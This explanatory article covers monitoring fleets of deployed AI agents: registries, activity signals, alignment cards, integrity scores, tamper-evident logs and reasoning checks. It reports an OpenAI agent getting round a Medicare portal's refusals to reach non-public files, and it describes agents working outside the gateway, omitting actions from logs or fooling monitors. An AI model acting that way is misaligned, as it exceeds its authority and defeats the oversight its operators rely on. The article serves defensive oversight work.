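# Fleet-level monitoring of deployed AI agents: integrity scores, coverage of declared values, and containment states

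## What a fleet of AI agents is and what its operators watch

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and set to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. It can query a database, send an email or run a command, then read the result and choose its next step, whereas a chatbot only returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, describes present uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

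An operator is the organisation that deploys AI agents and can stop them, and its fleet is all the agents it runs and is responsible for. An operator could read everything three agents did at the end of each day, but with several hundred it has to rely on summaries of which agents are running, whether their conduct matches what the operator declared they would do, how much of that declaration anyone has checked, and which agents someone has stopped. Fleet-level monitoring means producing these summaries and acting on them.

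Some fleets are already very large. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures for its own fleet in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and a second system reviews the activity afterwards. The first monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. The second flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. These are Anthropic's own counts, and an AI laboratory is not a typical workplace, but the proportions suggest how little of the record people read once a fleet is large.

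### Traces, gateways and monitors

An operator learns what an agent did from its trace, the stored record of its inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where available, written reasoning. Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an open format for describing and checking agents, includes a sample entry from a shopping assistant. The assistant scored two products 0.85 and 0.72, marked the second as sponsored, and chose the first. The entry records the choice, the stated reason for it, the values the assistant applied, and a note that no human approval was necessary because the assistant had only made a recommendation.

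An agent's own code can write traces, or the operator can collect them at a gateway. A gateway is a server through which the agents' model or tool traffic passes, and where the operator can record or block that traffic. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's agent about a claim. The agent sends the question through the gateway to the language model, which returns a request to look up the claim file. That request may also pass through the gateway before it reaches the database. The gateway adds a line to the trace each time traffic passes through it, but it can't record traffic that takes another route.

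The monitor is the program or second model that reads traces and judges them. It may hold an action until it has made a judgement, or it may read the trace later. Anthropic does both, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's reason: some behaviour is an immediate threat, and some develops gradually across several agents.

### Why uptime and error rates are not enough

Ordinary service monitoring tracks whether a program is running, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error. An agent can do well on all of these measures while acting against its instructions. Suppose the insurer's agent emails a claim file to the wrong policyholder. The operator's dashboard would show no problem, because the database responded promptly, the email went out and nothing crashed.

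tianpan.co's *Fleet Health for AI Agents*, a practitioner's blog post, makes the same argument with a fluent but false answer, which travels under HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, exactly as a true answer would. Its other case is an agent stuck in a reasoning loop whose response times stay within their limits. The post's figures on cost have no source behind them, though the argument does not need them.

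Some commercial consoles mostly show this kind of operational data. Mission Control, the agent console of Amazon Quick, shows the number of failed runs, active agents, routines completed today and runs this week. A failed run is one that ended with an error, so that count would not include the misdirected claim file. A user can open any run to see what the agent did, but this is much less useful for ten thousand runs than for ten.

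Testing a model before release does not fill the gap either. A tester chooses the inputs, often knows the right answers and can repeat a run as many times as the budget allows, and nobody loses money when a run fails. In deployment, customers choose the inputs, there is usually no answer key, and a payment may have left the account before anyone looks. Testers also cannot foresee every use. Anthropic's autonomy study acknowledges that "surprisingly little" is known about how people use agents in practice.

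The system being tested also keeps changing. According to tianpan.co, a conventional service runs two versions side by side for a few minutes during an upgrade, while a fleet of agents may mix model versions, prompts and tool configurations indefinitely. For example, one customer's contract may keep its agents on an old model while a tenth of the traffic tries new instructions. A test result therefore describes only the combination that was tested, which may not match what is running now.

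### The alignment card

To judge an agent's conduct, a monitor needs something to compare it with. In Mnemom's protocol this is the alignment card, a machine-readable statement of whom an agent serves, which values it declares, and what it may do, must not do and must escalate to a person. The protocol's example is again the shopping assistant:

| Field | Content of the sample card | What the field settles |
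|---|---|---|
| Principal | A human who has delegated authority | Whose interests the agent serves |
| Declared values | Principal benefit, transparency, minimal data; in conflict with deceptive marketing and hidden fees | The commitments a monitor may hold the agent to |
| Permitted actions ("bounded" in the protocol) | Search, compare, recommend | What the agent may do unasked |
| Forbidden actions | Share credentials, subscribe to services | What it may never do |
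| Escalation triggers | A purchase above 100 | When it must pass the decision to a person |
| Audit commitment | Traces in a set format, kept for 90 days and open to queries | What record will exist afterwards |

A program can check the lists of actions mechanically by looking up an action's name, but the usefulness of this check depends on how specific the operator makes the names. The protocol accepts an entry such as "exec: execute shell commands", and any action reported as "exec" then matches it, whether the command lists a directory or deletes one. Values are even harder to check. A lookup can't determine whether a recommendation was to the principal's benefit, so a person, or more often a model, has to interpret "benefit".

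Cards themselves can also be unclear, as the sample shows. It has a trigger for purchases above 100 and explains that these exceed the agent's autonomous spending limit, which suggests that the agent may spend 50 on its own. Yet buying is not among the permitted actions, so a purchase of 50 breaks the card if it is read literally but is routine if it is read sympathetically. A monitor has to apply one of these readings, and its verdict on the agent (the result of one check, such as clear, review needed or boundary violation) will depend on that choice as much as on what the agent did.

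One typed command with a list of values generates the card without changing the model or its instructions. The card is therefore a claim about the agent, and it may be false. Even an accurate card may permit bad behavior. For example, an agent whose card permitted hidden fees would pass its checks while charging them. Mnemom warns in its documentation that "Verified does NOT equal safe", that an agent can produce perfect traces while working against its principal, and that traces record decision points and can miss significant reasoning between them. Version 0.4.0 of Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, current in May 2026, has the same fields and warnings.

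### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the language of integrity scores and declared values comes from one company, Mnemom. It released the Agent Alignment Protocol and its companion, the Agent Integrity Protocol, which covers integrity checks, in February 2026. It also offers a hosted service that shows the whole fleet. Mnemom argues that a new protocol is needed because none of the existing ones records whose interests an agent is supposed to serve. MCP connects agents to tools, A2A lets agents negotiate tasks with one another, and AP2 authorises payments.

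Mnemom is a small vendor, and there is little evidence that others have adopted its protocols. Its public code repository showed two contributors in February 2026. In June, Glama's directory page *Mnemom* listed one GitHub star for the company's connector, a mark users give to projects they like. Another directory, Indexator, estimated the company's traffic at about 1,000 visits a month. Neither directory is a strong source, and businesses can run open code without leaving a public trace, so actual use is uncertain. Claims about results deserve even more caution. AiDOOS, a reseller, advertises a 64% reduction in preparation time for compliance audits, with no study to support the number.

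Larger firms sell or give away tools for much the same job under other names. MuleSoft makes software for connecting business systems, and its *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two gateway policies, one that flags risky behaviour in agent traffic and one that cuts off a flagged agent's access. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit has fleet monitoring, quarantine and kill switches, according to Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026), a self-assessment with a disclaimer that it is neither a certification nor a third-party audit. The "alignment" in its title means the toolkit's agreement with a framework from the US standards institute NIST, while Mnemom's protocol uses the word for an agent's service to its principal.

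The scores are as hard to compare as the terms. Microsoft scores trust from 0 to 1,000 in five tiers. Mnemom's protocol scores the similarity between a trace and a card from 0 to 1, while its commercial product, according to AiDOOS's listing, grades agents from AAA to CCC, like bonds. Nobody has published a conversion between these scales, and there is little reason to think they measure the same thing.

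No standard defines an integrity score, value coverage or a set of containment states. Mnemom lists several ISO and IEEE standards that its protocol supports, but it links cards and traces to general duties of documentation and transparency and cites no agreed formula for a score. Academics have not settled the terms either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) builds a "governance control plane" for agents and describes its terms as a working vocabulary, "not an established taxonomy". Readers of a fleet table therefore need to find out how its maker computed each column.

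### An insurer's 200 agents

As an illustration, an imaginary insurer runs 200 agents: 150 answer customers, 40 sort incoming claims and 10 pay them. Only the agents that pay claims may move money, so the cards permit different actions, but every card declares the same five values: accuracy, privacy, transparency, escalation and fair treatment. Each agent acts once a minute for 500 minutes a day, and a monitor checks every action. The regular schedule keeps the arithmetic simple, but real agents work in bursts and real monitors often check only a sample of actions. The monitor makes 500 checks per agent each day, or 100,000 across the fleet. Of these, 75,000 are on the agents that answer customers and only 5,000 are on those that pay claims.

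The insurer's fleet table has one row per agent and four columns:

- Integrity: a number that summarises the verdicts on the agent, here the share of the day's checks that came back clear.
- Value coverage: the share of the agent's declared values for which a current check exists and the agent has passed it.
- Activity: whether the operator has heard from the agent recently, judged by the time of last contact.
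- Containment: the limits that the operator currently imposes, from none through restricted, paused and quarantined to killed.

At the end of one working day, four of the 200 rows might look like this:

| Agent | Integrity | Value coverage | Activity | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer-017 | 100% (500 of 500) | 4 of 5 | Last contact under a minute ago | None |
| customer-112 | 99.6% (498 of 500) | 4 of 5 | Last contact under a minute ago | Restricted |
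| claims-08 | 100% (410 of 410) | 2 of 5 | Last contact 90 minutes ago | None |
| pay-03 | 99.5% (213 of 214) | 5 of 5 | Last contact 286 minutes ago | Paused |

The columns measure different things, and an operator who reads only the first will misjudge the agents. Pay-03 has the lowest integrity score of the four, and customer-112's is almost the same. But the insurer paused pay-03, which pays out money, after one bad verdict, and kept customer-112 working under tighter limits after two. The pause explains why pay-03 is silent. Claims-08 is also silent, although nobody at the insurer stopped it. Its integrity score is perfect, but the checks cover only two of its five values. It may have crashed or lost its connection, or it may still be sorting claims by a route that bypasses the gateway.

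## Which agents exist and whether they are running

Every percentage in a fleet table is a share of a total number of agents, so an operator has to establish that total first. If the insurer reports that 199 of its 200 agents are clear, a reader needs to know where the 200 came from. It usually comes from a registry, the operator's list of the agents it has recorded.

A registry entry can contain little information. In the format that Glama reproduces, a Mnemom entry has an identifier, a name, an organisation, a creation date and the time the agent was last seen. It also shows whether any person or organisation has claimed the agent, which means accepting accountability for it, so an agent can be listed without anyone having done so. An entry does not prove that the agent is running now, and an agent can run without one.

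### What counts as one agent

An "agent" can be a configuration (a model with its instructions and tools), a running instance of that configuration, or a sub-agent that an instance starts for one task. The insurer's 200 agents are long-running instances of three configurations, one for each kind of work.

Suppose one in ten of the customer agents' actions starts a sub-agent, which searches policy documents for two minutes and then ends. The customer agents take 75,000 actions a day, so they start 7,500 sub-agents. Over a 500-minute day, about 30 of these are running at any moment (7,500 × 2 ÷ 500). The insurer could truthfully report 3 agents if it counts configurations, 200 if it counts long-running instances, about 230 if it counts everything running at that moment, or 7,700 if it counts everything that ran that day.

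The choice also changes any rate the insurer publishes. If ten sub-agents mishandle a document, they are 0.13% of the day's 7,700 instances. If a different customer agent started each one, 5% of the 200 registered agents had a sub-agent that failed. Both figures are correct, but operators who count differently cannot compare their results.

Products count agents differently. Mnemom identifies an agent by a hash, a short code computed from the agent's name and its API key, the secret string that gives software access to a service. A hundred copies with the same name and key therefore share one hash. Replacing the key changes the hash, and because replacing keys is routine security practice, one agent could be counted as two unless the registry links the old hash to the new one. Bernstein's *Fleet mode*, the manual for a tool that runs agents on software repositories, describes a dashboard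 where each row is a project and the number of live agents is one of the columns.

Short-lived instances make any count unstable. An hourly scan of the insurer's systems would find about 30 of the 900 sub-agents started in that hour. Registering each one by hand does not solve the problem. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that if a person has to register an agent before it can act, people will skip the step or face such delays that they run the agent outside the controls. For their own platform's internal agents, they compute each identifier from the customer and agent type, and store no separate row for it.

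### Agents missing from the registry

Oswal and Cadeddu argue more broadly that an operator cannot assume its list of agents is complete, because anyone who can call an API can create one. The usual controls can miss an unlisted agent because each works only if the agent connects to it. An identity system authenticates an agent that presents itself, a policy engine rules on an agent that asks permission, and a ledger records an agent that acts through it. A control system that covers only registered agents therefore governs what they call "the compliant subset".

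The same reasoning applies to any control that waits for agents to contact it, but how much it matters depends on what an unregistered agent can reach. If the insurer's claims database accepts requests only from the gateway, and the gateway accepts only registered agents, an unregistered agent cannot read claim files there. It could still work on files that an employee has downloaded to a laptop. Oswal and Cadeddu give no figures on how common unregistered agents are or whether they behave worse than others. Both authors work for Aurite AI, which builds the control system they describe, and they say their paper describes a design used in a few private pilots and does not evaluate its results.

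One proposed way to find unregistered agents is to compare several imperfect sources: code that creates agents, records of deployed software, credentials and network behaviour. An investigator then looks for mismatches between them. Some are harmless, such as code for an agent that nobody deployed, but a running program that holds a credential found in no code is much more worrying.

Suppose the insurer's registry lists 200 agents and its deployment records show 203 running. When staff match the names, they find 198 agents on both lists, two registered agents that no longer run, and five running agents that nobody registered, even though the totals differ by only three. If the monitor reads only registered agents' traces, it covers 198 of at least 203 running agents, or at most 97.5%, and the fleet table does not show that the others exist. The true total may be higher, because an employee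 might run an agent under her own login and, as Oswal and Cadeddu note, later logs would not distinguish its actions from hers.

They have not put this into practice themselves. They have written and tested a scanner that searches code for agents, but their running system never calls it. The running system does a narrower kind of discovery. When an agent asks to do something the operator has not defined, the system refuses and records the type of action. It keeps only one row for each type so that an agent stuck in a retry loop can't fill the table. This method reveals new behaviour only by agents that ask permission.

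An operator can also lose track of a running agent. Bernstein's dashboard shows only the projects that the operator lists in a configuration file. If someone deletes a project's entry without stopping the project, its row disappears from the dashboard but its agents keep working.

### Rules for activity status

Any rule for activity status needs a signal and a time limit, and products differ on both.

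According to Glama's listing, Mnemom counts an agent as active if it was seen within the last hour, though the listing does not specify what kind of contact counts. One of the insurer's agents could crash just after making contact and still be labeled active for nearly an hour, during which it would normally have taken about sixty actions. The rule also overcounts short-lived agents. If the insurer registered every two-minute sub-agent, the 900 that had ended in the past hour would still be counted as active, along with the 30 that were running.

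Ability.ai's *Monitoring* (2026) describes a much shorter interval in its Trinity platform, where each running agent sends a small message, called a heartbeat, about every five seconds. After three missed heartbeats, Trinity alerts an operator but does not mark the agent as down, because a network fault could also stop heartbeats from arriving. Some agents run on older software that never sent heartbeats. Trinity labels these "unsupported" and never treats them as dead.

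Trinity's health checks are separate from its heartbeats and cover the agent's container, its network connection, and measures such as error rates. An agent is counted as "unknown" if it has no result or if its latest result is older than a set limit, 90 seconds by default, so the categories always add up to the whole fleet. This is better than leaving such agents out or showing their last good result, because the operator can see how many agents lack a current result. However, the regular checks are off until an administrator enables them, and until then an agent can be alive with its health unknown.

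*Monitor Agent Health*, from the messaging-software company HiveMQ, defines twelve statuses, including Pending, Running, Idle, Paused, Stopped and Failed. An idle agent is waiting for something to trigger its next cycle of work, while a paused one has been suspended by a user. HiveMQ gets this information from an orchestrator, the program that starts and supervises a group of agents. If the orchestrator stops reporting, HiveMQ marks it and all its agents as Stale and keeps their last known statuses, labeled as possibly out of date. The agents may still be running normally, so an operator who counted every stale agent as a crash could mistake one broken connection for dozens of failures.

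For comparison, Grafana Labs applies a 30-minute limit to telemetry collectors, which are ordinary programs that gather measurements from computer systems. It judges a collector's status by its last contact, any active alerts, and whether it loaded its configuration, and shows the collector in grey if no data has arrived yet. Bernstein checks each project every two seconds by default and marks any it cannot reach as offline.

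How short the time limit should be depends on the signal. If the operator infers activity from an agent's ordinary requests, an agent with no work looks the same as one that has crashed, and a limit of a few seconds would raise a false alarm in every quiet spell. Heartbeats continue when there is no work, so a short limit makes sense for them. But a heartbeat only shows that some process in or around the agent is running and can reach the server.

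The monitor itself also needs an activity status. Oswal and Cadeddu found that a verifier in their own system had shown a ready status for fifty days while verifying nothing. They blame status signals based on the absence of reported problems, since a disconnected component reports none either. *Monitoring* describes a similar fault in older versions of Trinity, which logged every clean-up of stalled tasks as "complete" even though a database error had undone it. An operator can guard against this by regularly sending the monitor a test case that it should flag and checking that it does.

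### What a green light can mean

A dashboard often has a single green light for each agent, which people may take to mean any of four things:

- Alive: the agent's process is running and can communicate.
- Healthy: its model, tools and data sources respond, and its steps finish without errors.
- Authorised: the operator has approved this agent in its present version, and its actions fall within its permissions.
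- Doing what was asked: its work serves the task that the user or operator set.

HiveMQ separates whether an agent is running from whether it is healthy. An agent can be Running while its model provider returns errors or its data source has stopped sending data. HiveMQ describes health as whether an agent is doing useful work, but measures it by working connections, cycles completed without error, successful model calls and incoming data. An agent that sorted every claim into the wrong queue would therefore still count as healthy.

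An agent can also be healthy without being authorised. Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of an agent whose outside software someone has replaced with a compromised version. The agent still proves its identity and requests only permitted actions, so its records look normal, although the operator never approved what is now running. Their control system does not yet check for this. An employee's unregistered agent may also do what she asked well without the organisation's approval. Conversely, an authorised payment agent may pay the wrong claim.

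### Why an agent has gone silent

At the end of the insurer's day, claims-08 had been silent for 90 minutes and pay-03 for 286. Mnemom's one-hour rule would give both the same result, even though the insurer paused pay-03 and does not know what happened to claims-08. Whether it can find out depends on which signals it collects. In the simplest case, they would look like this:

| What happened | Requests through the gateway | Heartbeat | Lifecycle status |
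|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no work | None | Continues | Idle |
| The agent crashed | None | Stops | Failed |
| A network fault cut off the agent and its orchestrator | None | Stops | Stale |
| The agent is working by a route outside the gateway | None | Continues | Running |
| The operator paused the agent | None | Depends on how the pause works | Paused |

Gateway traffic alone can't distinguish any of these cases. A heartbeat helps identify a crash, but it can't distinguish an idle agent from one that is bypassing the gateway, which is the more serious confusion. The lifecycle status helps here, because an agent that has been Running for 90 minutes without a request deserves investigation. The insurer could then check the claims database's access log. If claims-08 is still changing records, it is reaching the database by a route that avoids the gateway.

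Operators also need to distinguish paused agents from failed ones. Someone who mistakes a paused agent for a crashed one may restart it, undoing a colleague's decision to stop it. An average that leaves out paused agents may also rise only because the operator paused a bad one. Mnemom avoids part of the problem by storing containment and activity in separate fields. But according to Glama, only members of the agent's organisation receive the containment field. An outside business that looked up pay-03 would learn when it was last seen and that it was no longer active, but not that the insurer had paused it.

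Bernstein's manual is less clear about how a paused project appears on the dashboard. The pause command stops the project's background process, and the manual offers it as an alternative to stopping the server that the dashboard reads. The dashboard marks a project it cannot reach as offline. There is a separate "paused" state, but the manual does not explain how a stopped project would report it, so it is worth pausing a test project to see which label appears.

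### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that OpenAI was using the agent to research public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's refusals. It accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

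Nobody appears to have noticed the breach for weeks. Documents the government tabled in parliament in November, the basis of Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

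Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI identified the access, and another 29 before it told the agency. At a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited those 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and said it should have given notice sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He described the intrusion as "not super-sophisticated".

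The case shows why the four meanings of a green light need to be separated. The agent was alive, able to work, and pursuing the question it had been set, but it had no authority to enter the portal's non-public files. A heartbeat check would have stayed green throughout. OpenAI ran the agent itself and kept records of what it did, so from its side, at least, this was not one of Oswal and Cadeddu's unregistered agents. But OpenAI failed to spot the access in those records at the time. Services Australia had no such records and could have detected the access only from the portal's side.

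OpenAI could look back only because it had kept the records. By default, Trinity deletes health checks after seven days and execution logs after 30 days, but keeps a basic entry for each execution for 90 days. After 55 days, an operator using these defaults could see that a run had taken place but would no longer have its log.

OpenAI said its review of past agent testing covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than US$500,000 a day. It also said it had notified over 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that the review went back to November 2025.

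In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's agents' contact with three other government sites appeared normal and involved only public information. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the review would have caught such access, and Anthropic's witnesses gave no error rate.

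Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. This let the company report a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The quick report is encouraging, but one detected incident cannot show how many others the alarm would miss.

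The public still does not know why the government's own systems failed to detect the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese had said the investigation would examine this. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It also announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reported that the reporting duty has no start date and that the government expects to introduce its AI bill in early 2027. Such a duty might have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not shorten the time a company takes to notice an intrusion.

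## Integrity checks on a single agent

An integrity check compares an agent's conduct, reasoning or configuration with its alignment card or approved state. Operators need these checks because a heartbeat cannot show whether an agent is still the one they approved or whether it behaves as its card declares.

Vendors use the word "integrity" for three different comparisons, and an agent can pass one while failing another:

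| Check | What it compares | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The agent's instructions, model version and tools with the approved ones | What the agent did with them |
| Log | The stored trace with the trace as first written | Whether the trace was complete and true |
| Conduct | The agent's reasoning or actions with its card | Whether the monitor judged correctly, and whether the card permits harm |

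The insurer's agent that emailed a claim file to the wrong policyholder may have been using its approved instructions, model and tools, and its log may hold an accurate, unaltered record of the email. The agent would then pass the configuration and log checks, and only a conduct check could catch the breach of privacy.

### Checking the configuration

A configuration check usually compares hashes. The operator stores a hash of the approved instructions, and a program later computes a hash of the instructions in use and compares the two. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so a mismatch shows that the instructions changed but not whether the change matters. The same method works for the list of tools. It works less well for a rented model, because the operator does not have the model's files and has to trust the version name that the provider reports.

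The operator also has to choose what to hash. In Oswal and Cadeddu's example of a compromised tool, a check on the tool's name would pass, while a hash of its code would not match. If the tool runs on another company's server, the insurer cannot compute that hash.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out what an operator would need to show that a deployed agent is the one it documented. The record of each run must identify the model, the tool definitions and every control around them, such as an approval step, and all of these must match the versions in force. Operators have no standard place to record those controls. NIST's July 2026 draft documentation template covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work.

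A configuration can reveal a risk before anything goes wrong. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent may email any address in the world, although its task involves one outside lawyer. The operator can see from the tool list that this permission is too broad, but someone has to read the log to learn whether the agent ever used it.

### Protecting the log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades log protection on four levels. With no protection, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. An append-only log stops people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log ties each entry to the one before it. A signed log lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

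In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the previous entry. Suppose pay-03's log has 214 entries and someone changes the amount in entry 100. The hash of entry 100 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 101. To hide the change, they must rewrite entry 101, which changes its hash too, and so on up to entry 214. A computer can do this in moments, so a chain that only the operator holds is weak evidence that the operator hasn't altered the log. The evidence is much stronger if the operator regularly gives the latest hash to an outside party, because a rewritten chain will not match the outsider's copy.

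A digital signature is a code computed from an entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that entry. Mnemom signs each verdict it issues. Garden, writing for the company in *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, claims that nobody can forge these signatures. That is true only while the key stays secret, and even then the key's holder can sign a false entry.

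A Merkle tree lets an outsider confirm one entry without checking the whole chain. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level, and the outsider recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. Proving that one of the insurer's 100,000 daily checks is in the tree takes 17 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging agents' actions on a computer, cites an earlier result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees.

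A system can keep tamper-evident records of an agent's actions without slowing the agent much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that intercepts each action and writes the record before the action runs. Yet only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

Deleting old entries causes more trouble, because a chain with missing entries can no longer be verified. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives operators a choice between keeping the hashes and proofs of deleted records and accepting a date before which nobody can verify the log as a whole. An insurer that deletes its logs after 30 days faces this choice every month.

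### What an unaltered log can leave out

All of these methods protect existing entries. They cannot reveal an unrecorded action or show that an entry was true when written. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

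Zhao's invented case also shows how someone might discover this. The agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, and every signature verifies, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which without another record, such as one identifying the program that sent the email.

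Zhao also gives a short proof that better signatures cannot solve the problem. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both. Either answer to whether every email had approval would be wrong for one of the histories, so the log cannot settle the question. Signing the log does not help, because the signatures would cover the same two entries. A record from the mail gateway would distinguish the two histories, as long as the agent cannot alter it or send email by another route.

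So an operator can refute a claim about its agents much more easily than it can support one. One confirmed email without approval refutes the claim that every email had approval, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no email is missing from the record. The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate, and Zhao has not tested the method on real deployments. For the insurer, the obvious independent record is the bank's list of transfers, which staff could compare with the payment agents' logs every evening.

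*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The system guarantees that nobody has altered the events it recorded, but not that every event reached it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing hashes of agent records on a blockchain, warns that a matching hash does not by itself prove who wrote a record, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the content is true.

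Mnemom goes further by trying to prove that its own monitor's reports can be trusted. In its system, a language model lists concerns about an agent, and fixed rules turn those concerns into a verdict. Garden describes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm a calculation without seeing everything that went into it. The proof confirms that the verdict follows from the listed concerns but, as Garden acknowledges, not that the model's analysis was correct. If the model misses that a claim file went to the wrong person, it will list no concern, and the proof will confirm a verdict of "clear".

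### Judging an agent's reasoning between turns

Many language models write out some reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* (2026) describes a check on this text. Suppose a caller asks the agent customer-112 for a copy of a claim file, and the agent writes, "The address does not match our records, but sending the file will resolve the complaint." The check has four steps.

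1. A program extracts the reasoning from the model's response. Model providers store it in different places, so the protocol rates how reliable each extraction is, from 1.0 for Anthropic's models and 0.9 for OpenAI's and Google's down to 0.3 for reasoning that it has to find by matching text patterns.
2. The program writes a prompt for a second model. It contains a summary of the alignment card, a list of hard limits and concerns, the results of recent checks on the same agent, and the reasoning itself.
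3. The second model returns a verdict, a confidence level and any specific concerns. For customer-112, the second model should notice the conflict with the declared value of privacy.
4. The operator's software acts on the verdict. "Clear" lets the agent proceed, "review needed" leads to a warning or a pause, and "boundary violation" blocks the action.

The check takes about two seconds. In Mnemom's sample record, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, took 1.8 seconds. Whether that is fast enough depends on how the operator connects the check. In the protocol's sample code, the agent waits for the verdict before it acts, so the check can stop the claim file from going out. Garden writes that in Mnemom's hosted gateway, the agent receives the model's response without waiting for the analysis, which runs in the background. An agent that sends an email half a second after receiving the response will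 have sent it before the verdict is ready, so the operator can stop only the next step.

Mnemom acknowledges several other limits. The protocol can detect injected instructions, which an attacker plants in an email or web page to redirect the agent, but it does not keep them from reaching the model. It does not interrupt a response partway through, and it cannot analyse a model that does not expose its reasoning. A sophisticated attacker can also fool the second model.

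Judging thoughts also makes it harder to define a violation. Garden's sample verdict is a "boundary violation" by an agent that "considered payments API access", which its card forbade. The sample does not show whether the agent then used that access. An agent that considers a forbidden action and rejects it has arguably done what its operator wanted, and a monitor that flags every such thought will raise many false alarms. Mnemom lists over 500 automated tests of the protocol's software, but the code can run correctly while the second model judges badly.

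### Verifying traces afterwards

The companion protocol checks actions instead of thoughts, typically 30 to 60 seconds after they happen. Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol* applies five tests to a trace. Suppose pay-07 pays a claim of £4,000. Its card permits "pay claim", forbids "change bank details" and requires a person's approval above £5,000. The tests would run like this:

- Autonomy: is the action within the permitted list? "Pay claim" is on it, so the trace passes.
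- Escalation: did the agent pass the decision to a person when the card required it? The payment is below £5,000, so no approval was necessary.
- Values: do the values that the trace lists as applied match the declared ones? The trace lists accuracy and fair treatment, and the card declares both.
- Forbidden actions: did the agent do anything on the forbidden list? It did not.
- Behavioural similarity: how closely does the trace resemble the card in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1? Mnemom's own example scores 0.82.

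A trace that passes the other tests but scores below 0.50 on similarity gets a warning instead of failing outright. Version 0.4.0 of the *Agent Alignment Protocol* keeps the same tests and threshold.

Suppose pay-07 sent the £4,000 to the wrong claimant. The trace could still pass all five tests. The action has the same name, the amount is still below the limit, and the agent's software can list the same values. The similarity score would probably barely change, because the record would read much like that of a correct payment. To catch the error, the insurer would have to compare the payee with the claim file, which none of the five tests requires.

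The values test is especially weak because both sides of the comparison come from the agent's operator. The operator declares the values on the card, and the agent's own code may write the list of values applied. The test can detect an inconsistency between the two, but an agent that mistreats a customer can still record "fair treatment".

Nian and colleagues point out that a rule can be impossible to check if the log omits a field the rule depends on, however many events the log contains. For example, if pay-07's trace records a payment without its amount, nobody can tell from the trace whether the payment needed approval. Nian and colleagues would record such a case as "undecidable", distinct from both compliance and violation. Neither of Mnemom's protocols lists such a verdict, so an operator should check that its software does not count undecidable cases as clear.

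Mnemom presents the two protocols as complementary because one can check the agent's reasoning before it acts, and the other checks its traces and leaves a record afterwards. But both start from material that the agent or its software produced.

### Comparing an agent's tools with its declared skills

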